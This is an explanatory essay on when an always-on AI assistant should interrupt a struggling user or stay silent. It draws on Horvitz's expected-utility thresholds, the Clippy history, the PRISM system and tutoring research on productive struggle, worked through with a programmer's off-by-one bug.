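# When an always-on AI assistant should stay silent and let the user struggle

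## What an always-on assistant decides at each moment

An always-on assistant is an AI system that continuously observes a user's activity and can start an exchange itself. It may watch a screen, listen to a conversation or see through the camera in a pair of glasses, and it can offer help that nobody requested. Its designers therefore have to decide when it should keep quiet even though it has something useful to say. Chatbot designers could mostly ignore this question because chatbots answer when someone writes to them. Researchers who study interruptions, tutoring and software design have worked on parts of the problem for decades. It became a practical matter for the general public in 2026, when several large companies released always-on assistants.

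Suppose a programmer has been stuck on a bug for six minutes. Her program adds up a company's invoices by month, but December is missing from the report. She has run the test three times and opened the data file, which does contain the December invoices. She hasn't typed anything for the last forty seconds. The assistant watching her screen found the bug in the first minute. Her loop uses `range(1, 12)`, which in Python excludes the upper limit and stops at 11, so the program skips December. Changing the 12 to 13 would fix it.

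The assistant has to decide whether to tell her. She may be seconds away from seeing it herself. She may have a deadline at noon and no interest in how `range` works, or she may be learning Python, in which case this is what she sat down to learn. She may not be thinking about the problem at all. In each case, the screen shows the same failed test and a cursor that isn't moving.

### What the assistant has to go on

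*Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) applies the term "overhearing agent" to a system built on a large language model (LLM) that follows what people say or do and helps without joining the conversation. While a patient describes symptoms, the agent might put relevant case histories on the doctor's tablet. The term comes from research in the early 2000s on networked computer systems, in which some programs listened to the messages that others exchanged and made suggestions. In the proposed design, the model first reasons in text that the user never sees. It then either calls a function, such as showing a document or setting a timer, or stays silent by calling none.

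The evidence such a system receives depends on the channel. Speech carries pauses, hesitations and changes of tone that can point to confusion. However, most of the earlier systems that Zhu and Callison-Burch surveyed transcribed speech before passing it to the language model, and a plain transcript loses much of that information. Text on a screen has no tone of voice, but it has no transcription errors and comes with more context. For example, an assistant that reads the programmer's editor also has the rest of her code. Video shows posture, objects and physical progress, such as which step of a recipe a cook has finished. A calendar gives less detail, but it can show that a meeting has begun or that a deadline is near.

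Smart glasses combine several of these channels. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) describes their input as a stream of first-person video, speech, surrounding sound, motion, location, gaze, hands and nearby objects, although any given pair captures only some of these. In the paper, the system should maximize expected usefulness to the wearer within fixed limits on delay, energy, heat, privacy risk and what the paper calls "social disruption cost". Because disruption has a fixed limit, the glasses should not interrupt a conversation if doing so would exceed that limit, however useful the remark would be.

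An always-on assistant can work without a large model examining every second. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in some glasses, a low-power chip listens for wake words and tracks movement while the main processor sleeps until the chip detects an event or a sign that the wearer wants something. For most of the day, this simple filter keeps the assistant silent without the more capable model being run.

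None of these channels contains the user's intention, so an overhearing agent has to infer it. Asking would interrupt the user before the agent has decided whether to interrupt.

### From silence to action

An unprompted intervention is any message, hint or action that the assistant starts without a request. At each moment, the assistant chooses whether to intervene and, if so, how much to reveal. In the programmer's case, the assistant's choices are roughly as follows.

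| Intervention | What she gets | What remains for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Find the fault, understand it and fix it |
| Quiet visual cue | A faint mark in the margin beside the loop | Notice the mark, then the same |
| Question | "Which months does this loop visit?" | Work out the answer and see why it matters |
| Hint | "Check where `range` stops." | Find the rule and apply it |
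| Partial solution | "`range` leaves out its upper limit." | Change the number |
| Full answer | "Change 12 to 13." | Type it |
| Action | The assistant edits the line and reruns the test | Check the edit, if she notices it |

Restraint means staying silent, or saying less than one could, even though help is available. It therefore covers more than the top row, since an assistant that knows the answer but asks a question is also showing restraint. A partial solution may involve very little restraint. Once the programmer has read that `range` leaves out its upper limit, only a keystroke is left. This amounts to a solution handover, which means giving the user the answer or leaving only a trivial step to do.

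The table is ordered by how much of the work the assistant takes over, which differs from how much each action interrupts the user. A spoken question can break the user's train of thought even though it gives away almost nothing. A silent edit doesn't interrupt the user at the time, but it leaves nothing to work out. The medium also matters, because users can leave a sidebar note until they are ready to look at it, but they hear a spoken message immediately. Some current products already interrupt very little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a new feature in the coding tool Codex that predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept the text and then edit it, and nothing goes out until the user sends it.

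### Two kinds of error

A false alarm is an intervention that the user did not need or want at that moment. A missed intervention is silence when the user needed help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, which presented an early feature for unprompted suggestions in September 2025, gives tips for a project the user has already finished as an example of a false alarm. Missed interventions are harder to illustrate because nobody sees them. For example, a programmer who loses half an hour to an incorrect number does not know that the assistant had the answer after one minute.

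An assistant that speaks up more readily generally misses fewer chances to help but raises more false alarms. Engineers describe this tradeoff with precision, the share of interventions that were useful to the user, and recall, the share of moments calling for help in which the assistant gave it. In an earlier experiment that Zhu and Callison-Burch report, an agent that waited for the user to activate it had one-fifth as many activations as one that was always active. They suggest that waiting may reduce suggestion fatigue, the weariness that comes from too many offers, but add that users cannot always tell when they should have called for help. The activation count alone cannot settle whether waiting is better, because some of the missing four-fifths would presumably have been useful.

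Whether six minutes of silence is an error depends on what the help is for. Performance is how well someone does now, possibly with help, while learning shows in what they can do later without it. If the assistant tells the programmer to change 12 to 13, December appears in the report within seconds and her performance improves. But if she works alone next month and her loop over the days of January stops at the 30th, the fix taught her nothing that lasted. With a deadline at noon, she would rightly regard the silence as a missed intervention. If she is working through an exercise on loops, the same silence may be the best thing the assistant can offer, and the full answer may set her back even if she is grateful for it.

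That gratitude is a problem for measuring such a system. Improved performance shows immediately in a passing test or a click on "accept", while evidence about learning appears weeks later on a different task, if anyone collects it. Tuning an assistant on immediate reactions would count the full answer as a success in both cases.

### Why a chatbot can mostly ignore this

A chatbot stays silent until someone types a question, which shows that they want help with a particular problem now. The chatbot may still answer badly or give away too much, but it doesn't have to guess whether to speak. Without a request, an always-on assistant has to estimate whether the user wants help, with what, and when.

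It also has to make the estimate over and over, so an error rate that would be excellent in a chatbot can make an always-on assistant unbearable. An assistant that considers speaking every ten seconds makes 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour day. If the programmer would welcome help at ten of those moments, and the assistant catches all ten but wrongly speaks up at 1 per cent of the others, it raises about 29 false alarms. Nearly three of every four interventions are then unwelcome. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would be similarly lopsided, because people don't need help during most of a working day.

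Current models are poorly prepared for this decision. Zhu and Callison-Burch point out that developers have built many agents on the assumption that people will invoke them only when they need help. An overhearing agent may receive a lot of input that calls for no suggestion, so a model that has always treated input as a request must now do nothing in response to most of it.

### Products that start exchanges themselves

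The clearest case among the products of 2026 is OpenAI's dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September as "always-on agents" that work towards a user's goals between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer and access to the apps that the user connects. On 28 October, OpenAI began letting dots text some subscribers in the United States on their own initiative. On 2 December it extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* it promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up, or that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less.

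Sabrina Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of AI agents, writes in *Dots opens up* that she set one up and began receiving notifications without any further input. She calls the observations amazing, but this is one person's early impression, with no rate of false alarms. She also reports that OpenAI is working on dots that join meetings, take notes and answer questions privately, which would make them similar to the overhearing agents described in research.

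Meta's Muse, launched in September, is similar. According to Meta (2026), it remembers what matters to a person and can therefore "make suggestions unprompted", for example by turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. It keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or it needs approval. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) sees a commercial reason for this behaviour. People often do not know where to begin with an empty chat box, and he argues that an assistant that makes the first move gets them past that point.

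Siegler counts Google's Gemini Spark among the rivals, but it is a borderline case. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) describes a feature for handing over long, time-consuming tasks. *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that since August users have been able to start such a task with a spoken request. In both accounts, the user still starts the exchange.

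Smart glasses have the sensors to offer unprompted help, but they mostly don't offer it yet. In 2025 Google Research presented *Sensible Agent*, a design for unobtrusive assistance through augmented-reality glasses, arguing that existing agents relied mainly on spoken commands. Yuan and colleagues still describe proactive glasses as a future technology, and they warn that such help can interrupt attention or act on a wrong guess about what the wearer wants. Glasses may soon offer more unprompted help, since Meta plans to bring Muse to its own.

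The companies have given more thought to what these assistants may do than to when they may speak. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but Meta lists no setting for how often it may offer a suggestion. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can choose what a dot does on its own and can pause it at any time, but pausing is too broad a control for someone who only wants fewer remarks. The advertised examples are also mostly chores, such as claiming refunds, that hardly anyone wants to get better at. An assistant that takes over the whole chore does the user little harm beyond the interruption and the occasional mistake. The programmer's case is harder because she might need to be able to do the work she could hand over.

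### Four views

People disagree about what an always-on assistant should do when a user is struggling but has not asked for help. One view is that it should speak whenever the expected benefit outweighs the interruption, and the computer scientist Eric Horvitz turned that comparison into a decision rule. Researchers on tutoring give a reason to withhold even welcome help, which is that the user may learn more by struggling. They call the problem of balancing help against the learner's own effort the assistance dilemma. Others would let the user decide, either by asking for help or by setting in advance when the assistant may interrupt. The makers of proactive assistants hold that help should come before anyone asks for it, because people often do not know what to ask for or that help is available.

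## The view that an assistant should speak when the benefit outweighs the interruption

This view took its standard form in 1999, in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, was writing about software that handled email and calendars. He argued that a program should act without instructions only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The comparison therefore requires an estimate of how likely the user is to want help and a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be.

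### Four outcomes and a threshold

The user either wants help or doesn't, and the assistant either speaks or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For the programmer with the missing December invoices, the utilities might look like this.

| | She wants help | She doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant speaks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
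| The assistant stays silent | 0.3 | 1.0 |

These numbers are invented. Silence gets the full 1.0 when she doesn't want help, because nothing disturbs her. An unwanted remark slightly disrupts her concentration. Silence when she wants help is by far the worst outcome, because she keeps losing time to the bug.

Let p be the probability that she wants help. Speaking is worth 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), and silence is worth 0.3p + 1.0(1 − p). If the assistant estimates p at 0.4, speaking is worth 0.84 and silence 0.72, so it should speak. If it estimates p at 0.1, speaking is worth 0.81 and silence 0.93, so it should stay silent.

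The answer changes at the probability where the two sums are equal. To find that point for any set of utilities, let B be the gain from wanted help, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and let C be the cost of an unwanted interruption, here 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. Compared with silence, speaking gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. These balance when

pB = (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p = C/(B + C).

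This is the threshold probability above which speaking has a higher expected value than silence. For the programmer, it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

The threshold may seem low, since an assistant acting right at it would be unwelcome three times out of four. It follows from the assumption that wanted help does three times as much good as an unwanted interruption does harm. In the imaginary working day, the ten welcome interventions gain 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 and the roughly 29 false alarms lose 29 × 0.2 = 5.8. By this calculation, an assistant that many people would find unbearable is very slightly worth having, if 0.2 really is all the harm a false alarm does.

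### What moves the threshold

A needless remark does more harm when the user is concentrating deeply. If the programmer has the whole structure of her code in her head, the utility of interrupting her for nothing might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. C then rises to 0.6, and the threshold to 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. An assistant that puts p at 0.4 should now say nothing, although its estimate of what she wants hasn't changed. Horvitz gives deep focus as an example, along with two changes that lower the threshold. Silence does more harm when a user is rushed, and a suggestion is less likely to cover the user's work on a bigger screen.

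An irreversible error lowers the threshold much further. Suppose the programmer is about to run a script that overwrites the only copy of the December invoices. If a warning she needs does nineteen times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the threshold is 1/20. The assistant should speak on a 5 per cent chance that she has overlooked the problem, even if she is concentrating hard. (Fitting a loss that large on a scale from 0 to 1 would mean shrinking the everyday utilities, but only the ratio of B to C affects the threshold.) The threshold rises when the assistant's own action is hard to undo, because an unwanted edit to the only copy of a file does far more harm than an unwanted remark, which makes C larger.

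### Asking first

Horvitz adds a third option, asking whether the user wants help, with one utility for when she does and another for when she doesn't. Suppose a small on-screen "Want a hint?" has a utility of 0.75 if the programmer wants one, because she has to reply before she gets it, and 0.95 if she doesn't, because she can ignore it. With the original utilities for speech and silence, the assistant should stay silent when p is below 0.10, ask when it is between 0.10 and 0.50, and help without asking when it is above 0.50.

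Being able to ask first lowers the assistant's threshold for breaking the silence from 0.25 to 0.10, so it will approach her more often, even though asking sounds like the more restrained policy. If the question disturbed her as much as unwanted help does, asking would not be the best choice at any probability. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on unprompted help, adds that a question provides useful information only if the answer could change what the assistant does next. If the assistant would show her the hint whatever she said, asking first only gives her something else to deal with.

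Horvitz built these choices into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. His team trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to scheduling. When the user opened a message, the classifier estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it couldn't work out an exact time, it showed the relevant week instead, so the user was near the right place even if the guess was poor. Users could set the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

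LookOut had a separate model of when to speak, because an offer that arrives while someone is still reading is a nuisance even if they will want it ten seconds later. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand. The wait grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for short messages, then steeply, then levelling off. LookOut used a default curve to delay its offers, and it could fit a new one to each user by watching them handle email. After asking a question, it waited longer for an answer if the user probably wanted the service, or if its microphone picked up a "hmmm". If no answer came, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and vanished.

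Horvitz's paper shows that someone could build software around the rule, but not that the rule picks good moments to speak. He did not report a trial of whether people got more done with LookOut than without it.

### Lumière and Clippy

Horvitz's group had already tried to get a related idea into a widely used product. The Lumière project, which began at Microsoft in 1993, used Bayesian networks (models that update probabilities as evidence comes in) to infer what Excel users were trying to do and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) lists the signs the models used, including searching through several menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, and undoing a command just after giving it. When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion and a "volume control" for adjusting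 the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed, and the prototype did not offer the same help again until its inference about the problem changed.

Microsoft released a descendant of this research, the Office Assistant, with Office 97. Most people know it as Clippy, the name of its default paperclip character. It could recognize thousands of possible goals, compared with about 40 problems for the Excel prototype, but it lacked many of the prototype's other features. Horvitz and colleagues write that it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not account for the user's competence and considered only a few recent actions. It also left out the part that decided when to offer help, and the Bayesian models ran only when the user asked for something.

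Clippy interrupted people anyway, because the Office team had added a different mechanism. Horvitz recounts in *Lumiere Project* that a fairly simple set of rules made the character appear with tips. When his group heard of the plan, they worried that users would find it distracting. Under the best-known rule, when someone started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, Clippy remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter.

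Steven Sinofsky, who helped to build Office 97, gives the product team's side in _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, from Hardcore Software. He agrees that the letter rule was a mistake, and even calls it the mistake, but he rejects the researchers' later complaint that Microsoft had used too little of their technology. He thinks the Bayesian approach was inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands, and too many possible decisions at any moment, for the guesses to be truly helpful.

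We can learn little about weighing benefits against interruptions from Clippy's failure, which people often cite as proof that unprompted help fails, because the version that used a threshold to weigh them never reached the public. The letter rule does show that an assistant can guess a user's goal correctly and still offer unwanted help. Someone who types "Dear" and a name is almost certainly writing a letter, but most people writing a letter don't want help with it.

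### PRISM

PRISM, a system that Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM*, estimates two probabilities at each moment, one that the user needs help and one that the user would accept an offer. It also has two costs, one for a false alarm and one for a missed intervention. Fu and colleagues derive its rule in much the same way as Horvitz's. Speaking costs something if the user rejects the offer, so its expected cost is (1 − acceptance) × false-alarm cost. Silence costs something if the user needed help and would have taken it, so its expected cost is acceptance × need × missed-help cost. The assistant should speak when the first sum is no larger than the second, which happens when

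acceptance ≥ false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + need × missed-help cost).

If the programmer certainly needs help, this is the same as Horvitz's threshold. With her original numbers, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.6 for missed help, the assistant should then speak if the chance that she will accept its offer is at least 0.25. The threshold rises to 0.40 if the chance that she needs help is 0.5, and to 0.77 if it is 0.1. So the assistant should sometimes stay silent even when she might well accept its offer.

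PRISM makes quick estimates and reasons at greater length only when the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, where more thought could change the decision. This happened in about 11 per cent of cases. In one comparison, 29 per cent of offers were unwanted when the model always answered fast, 25 per cent when it always reasoned slowly, and 21 per cent when it reasoned slowly only in the borderline cases. This last approach was almost as fast as always answering fast.

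Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, a collection of recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. At each event an agent either offers help or stays silent, and three language models judge by majority vote whether the user needed help and would have accepted it. More than half of the offers from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, were unwanted. The share was 28 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the larger reasoning model used to train PRISM, and 23 per cent for PRISM. PRISM missed only about 1 per cent of the chances to help. Human experts preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 by a similar margin.

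The following counts fit the published percentages for the 233 test events. They suggest that these results are not evidence that an assistant can learn restraint, although they look like it.

| | Welcome offers | Unwanted offers | Missed interventions | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 60 | 3 | 13 |
| PRISM | 178 | 53 | 2 | 0 |

By these counts, PRISM spoke at 231 of the 233 events, more often than DeepSeek-R1 did, and it should have spoken at the other two. It scored better because the judges liked more of its offers. That is an improvement in deciding what to say, but little of its score came from knowing when to say nothing. An agent that faces 2,880 decisions a day, nearly all of which call for silence, needs that second skill.

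Raising the penalty for a false alarm makes PRISM quieter. When Fu and colleagues raised it from a quarter of the penalty for missed help to 1.2 times that penalty, the share of unwanted offers fell from 30 to 23 per cent. But PRISM then missed about 10 per cent of the chances to help, having missed none at the most eager setting. The penalties stay fixed during a session, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Missed help may matter more as a deadline approaches, and a false alarm may matter less once someone is visibly stuck.

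### The value of waiting

The threshold compares speaking now with not speaking at all, but an always-on assistant that stays silent can still speak a few seconds later. Tang and colleagues therefore count the option to keep watching and speak later as part of the value of silence. An assistant should speak only if speaking now is better than the best it could do by waiting.

With the programmer's original numbers, where p is 0.4, speaking now beats permanent silence by 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. But suppose that within thirty seconds she will either scroll to the faulty loop, which shows that she doesn't need help, or rerun the same failing test, which shows that she does. An assistant that waits to see which she does will never interrupt her needlessly. If the delay takes 0.1 off the value of help, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the assistant should wait even though p is well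 above the threshold of 0.25. Waiting remains better until the delay takes off 0.3, half the value of the help.

Real behaviour rarely gives such clear evidence, and weaker evidence makes waiting less valuable. Waiting also has no value if she is about to overwrite the only copy of the invoices, because the warning would come too late. Still, the example shows that although an assistant has no reason to speak below Horvitz's threshold, it may have good reason to wait a little longer even above it.

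Tang and colleagues also treat permission as a hard limit outside the calculation, which affects the assistant's actions more than its remarks. If the programmer never allowed the assistant to edit her file, it may not do so, however large the expected benefit.

### A cost that keeps coming back in pieces

The idea that interruptions have drawbacks persists in current practice. Google Labs, for instance, describes silence as an explicit decision for an agent that works alongside a developer, because breaking the developer's flow does real harm. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An surveys two bodies of research that have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers worked out the drawbacks of interruption rigorously but had no software capable of giving much help. The agents of 2024 to 2026 are capable, but An argues that their designers have rediscovered these drawbacks "only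 in fragments", such as false alarms, mental load, social violations and computing, and finds no work that puts them together.

PRISM fits this description well. It penalizes false alarms and limits its use of slow reasoning, but it doesn't model how deeply the user is concentrating. The design for smart glasses by Zhang and colleagues limits social disruption. ProMemAssist, another system for glasses that Tang and colleagues cover, times its messages using a model of the wearer's working memory. A designer could in principle add all of these factors together, but would need to measure them in a common unit, and there is no agreed way to convert an awkward moment at dinner into seconds of lost concentration.

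An thinks that evaluation is what holds the field back. Health apps can randomize whether they send a prompt at a given moment and then measure a validated outcome. General assistants have no such outcome, so developers have no shared measure of success to train them on. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) similarly found that judging help with step-by-step tasks requires measures specific to the application. *ProAgentBench* (2026) objects that most existing datasets consist of interactions written by language models, which miss the randomness of human decisions and the bursts in which real work happens. This objection partly applies to ProactiveBench, whose training events are synthetic but whose 233 test events are real.

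### Who supplies the numbers

Horvitz's derivation is sound if one accepts that an assistant should maximize expected utility, and few people would defend interrupting someone when the expected harm exceeds the good. But somebody has to supply the values of B and C, and a mistake in them can matter as much as a mistake about the user. If an assistant assumes that C is 0.2 when the programmer's concentration makes it 0.6, it will speak when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, and those interventions will on average leave her worse off, even if its estimates of what she wants are perfect.

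The developer can choose the numbers, as Microsoft did with LookOut's defaults, but the user is the one who loses the train of thought. Users can choose them, though few people could rate the cost of an interruption from 0 to 1. Lumière's slider avoided that difficulty by letting people ask for more or fewer interruptions, which sets the threshold without separate values for B and C. Software can also estimate the cost from behaviour. BusyBody, a later Microsoft system mentioned in *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, did this using contextual signs such as a person's activity on the computer.

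The problem is harder when several people are listening. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a study of agents in group chats, points out that a remark in a group takes several people's attention at once. Its test compares an agent's timing with the judgements of the people who took part, whereas earlier benchmarks usually specified a single correct moment. If one person badly wants the answer and another is in the middle of a thought, someone has to decide how much weight to give each, and Horvitz's rule doesn't specify how.

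### Acceptance and benefit

The benefit of speaking is hard to observe, so designers tend to measure whether users accept the advice instead. Research for the Lumière project showed the problem with this early on. Before building the prototype, Horvitz and colleagues had experts in another room watch people using Excel and type advice that appeared on a second screen. The users knew only that an experimental help system was making guesses. They took the advice seriously even when it was wrong, and often began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the goal correctly, and gave more of the same advice. An assistant that learned from such reactions would count its bad advice as successful while leading the user further from her goal.

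Acceptance data also don't cover the moments when the assistant was silent. Tang and colleagues point out that the system sees a rejection after a bad suggestion, but after a silence it can't observe whether help would have been useful. They add that a high acceptance rate can come from picking easy users or from persuasive defaults. When Fu and colleagues removed the estimate of need from PRISM and let the system decide by acceptance alone, more than half of its offers were unwanted. They explain that people often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

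Yet PRISM's formula retains part of the problem, because it applies a penalty for speaking only when the user rejects the offer. The estimate of need raises the bar for offering help she doesn't need, but if she accepts it, the formula applies no penalty. Of the 13 datasets and studies that Tang and colleagues compare, only two measured any outcome for people, and none followed individuals over a long period.

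If the programmer is learning Python, she may learn less when the assistant gives her an answer, even one she gladly accepts. A designer using Horvitz's rule can count that loss against speaking, and tutoring researchers have spent decades trying to measure it.

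## The view that help should be withheld so that the user learns

A tutor who watches a student work has to choose many times an hour between helping and holding back. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007, in a review of experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student through a maths problem and can offer a hint at each step. Giving help speeds the task, but a student who gets too much may finish the problem no better prepared for the next one. Withholding help makes the student do the thinking, though they may get nowhere if they have too little.

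Advocates of direct instruction have long argued for more help, while advocates of discovery and learning by doing have argued for less. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a reference page from a learning research centre, predicts that neither side will prove entirely right. The best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows.

The risk of giving too much help is a reason for an always-on assistant to hold back even when an interruption would do no harm. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) points out that current language models tend to answer instead, because their training has rewarded immediate helpfulness.

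### Recalling and rereading

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term desirable difficulty for a condition that slows performance during practice but improves later retention or transfer. Recalling something instead of rereading it is among the best-studied examples.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they remembered of the other, with no feedback on what they had missed. Each student took one final test, either five minutes, two days or a week later, which measured how much of each passage they recalled.

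| Delay before the final test | After rereading | After trying to recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

In a second experiment, with 180 students, one group spent four periods reading a passage, and another read it for one period and then tried three times to recall it. The readers scored higher after five minutes (83 per cent against 71) but much lower after a week (40 per cent against 61), even though they had read the text about 14 times, compared with three or four times for the other group. The readers had also been more confident that they would remember it, which is a problem for letting users judge what helps them.

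If a researcher had tested everyone after five minutes, they would have recommended the wrong method. Developers who judge an assistant by whether the user clicks "accept" are measuring even earlier.

Producing an answer might teach more than reading one because the later test requires people to rebuild the material from memory, and only the group that produced answers had practised doing that. The programmer is in a similar position. If she reads "Change 12 to 13", she learns how to correct one line of code. If she finds the fault herself, she has to ask which months the loop visits, and she will need to ask the same question next month about the loop that stops at 30 January.

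But Roediger and Karpicke's students were recalling a text they had just read, and they got about 70 per cent of it at the first attempt. They had to make an effort, but they weren't stuck. The experiments support making people recall what they have already studied, but they don't show whether someone learns from failing to find an answer they have never seen.

### Learning at impasses

VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, looked at students who were stuck. They recorded 42 university physics students solving five problems, each with the help of one of two experienced tutors. Much like an always-on assistant, the tutor could see a copy of the student's screen and talk to the student, by phone from another room, but couldn't change anything on the screen.

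Before and after the session, the students took the same test, which checked separately whether they could apply each of several principles of mechanics. For each principle a student missed on the first test, VanLehn and colleagues examined what happened when it came up in the session. They call it an impasse if the student gets stuck, makes an error, or takes the right step but shows doubt. The counts below cover four principles.

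| What happened when the principle came up | Students who could apply it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The student reached an impasse | 33 of 62 (53%) |
| The tutor took the step | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| The student took the right step without hesitation | 2 of 19 (11%) |

The clearest comparison concerns the principle that two objects moving together can be treated as a single body. The problem asked for the acceleration of "the two-block system", which strongly hinted that students should treat the blocks as one. Sixteen students did so without comment, and none of them could apply the principle on the later test. Nine chose the wrong body or expressed doubt about the right one, and six of those nine could apply the principle afterwards. The sixteen had taken a correct step from the wording without understanding it, and nothing in their work showed this. The same is true when a programmer accepts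 a good suggestion without understanding it.

Once a student was stuck, the tutor's words mattered less than VanLehn and colleagues had expected, with some exceptions. When a student wrote a wrong equation for the distance an object travels and the tutor explained the mistake, four out of six students learned the right equation. When the tutor corrected the equation without explaining, one out of seven did. These numbers are tiny, but "Change 12 to 13" is also a correction without an explanation. Longer explanations did no better. Tutors derived the equation mathematically for eight students, and none learned it.

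VanLehn and colleagues conclude that tutors should let the student reach an impasse, prompt them to find the right step and explain it, and supply an explanation only if the student has tried and failed. They suspect that a tutor's words often work just by making the student think harder. In an experiment they cite, Michelene Chi and colleagues (2001) limited tutors to prompts with no content, and their students learned as much as students with ordinary tutoring. However, Chi's students had a textbook to consult. A prompt such as "What do you think is going on?" may not help someone who is stuck without such a source.

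The impasse result calls for caution. VanLehn and colleagues observed what the tutors chose to do, so the tutors may have stepped in more often where a student was unlikely to learn anyway. In an earlier analysis of the same sessions, students who took a step unaided learned more, but the link disappeared once the analysis controlled for how easy each principle was. The second test came at the end of the session, so it could not measure whether the learning lasted. Getting stuck was also far from enough for learning, since 29 of the 62 impasses led to no measurable gain.

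VanLehn (2007) describes an experiment in which Wood and Middleton (1975) watched adults teach young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give the child just enough information to move on. Three tutors mostly demonstrated the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, and Wood and Middleton called the result "disastrous".

### Failing first and being taught afterwards

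Productive struggle is effort without help that leads to learning, and the learning scientist Manu Kapur has designed lessons around it. In his method, productive failure, students begin with a problem that depends on a concept they haven't been taught. In one task, they invent a measure of how consistently footballers score before they know about standard deviation. They usually work in groups and think of several methods, none of them quite right. A teacher then goes through their attempts, explains what each one misses, and uses them to introduce the standard solution.

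The failed attempt is supposed to prepare students for the explanation by making them use what they already know and see where it falls short. A student who finds that two players have the same average has a reason to care about how spread out their scores are. If students are given the formula for spread first, they may learn to apply it without understanding what it is for.

In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur published a meta-analysis of 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between students who tried to solve problems before being taught and students who were taught first. The students who started with problems scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of understanding and transfer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, an average student in that group would outscore about 64 per cent of the students taught first. The advantage was generally larger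 when lessons followed Kapur's design more closely, especially when students worked in groups and the teacher built on their own solutions.

The order made no difference to how well students carried out a procedure (the estimate from 51 comparisons was −0.03). Sinha says in *Study*, a Tech & Learning article about the research, that a student who only has to compute a standard deviation will do just as well with instruction first. The advantage appears when the student has to explain why the steps work or use them on a different kind of problem.

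However, children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better with instruction first, as did students learning general skills, such as how to test one variable at a time in an experiment. The result for general skills matters for the programmer, since finding a bug by changing one thing at a time is one such skill. Sinha and Kapur's explanation is that a student who doesn't yet know how to investigate may not notice that their attempts are failing.

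The average of 0.36 deserves some caution too. Kapur was assessing his own method, and he and Sinha searched among papers that cited his earlier work. About half of the comparisons were not randomized, and in many of these the two groups differed in more than the order of the lesson. Sinha and Kapur also report an estimate of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. Such bias normally inflates effects, so a correction that more than doubles this one is hard to trust, and 0.36 is the safer figure.

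Gains in an actual course look larger but are harder to interpret. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), an ETH Zurich news release, describes a university course in which students could attempt difficult problems before five important lectures each semester. About 60 per cent did, and their pass rate was 20 per cent higher than the usual 55 per cent, but students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better anyway.

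These studies compared early help with late help, and both groups received the teaching, so they don't support an always-on assistant leaving someone alone with a problem indefinitely. The theory of impasses doesn't support that either. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) stress that an impasse is productive only if the student gets out of it. In their chemistry sessions, recovery became less likely the longer students stayed stuck. An assistant that stays silent both while the programmer struggles and after she gives up omits the teaching that followed the struggle in Kapur's lesson.

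### The case for showing beginners the answer

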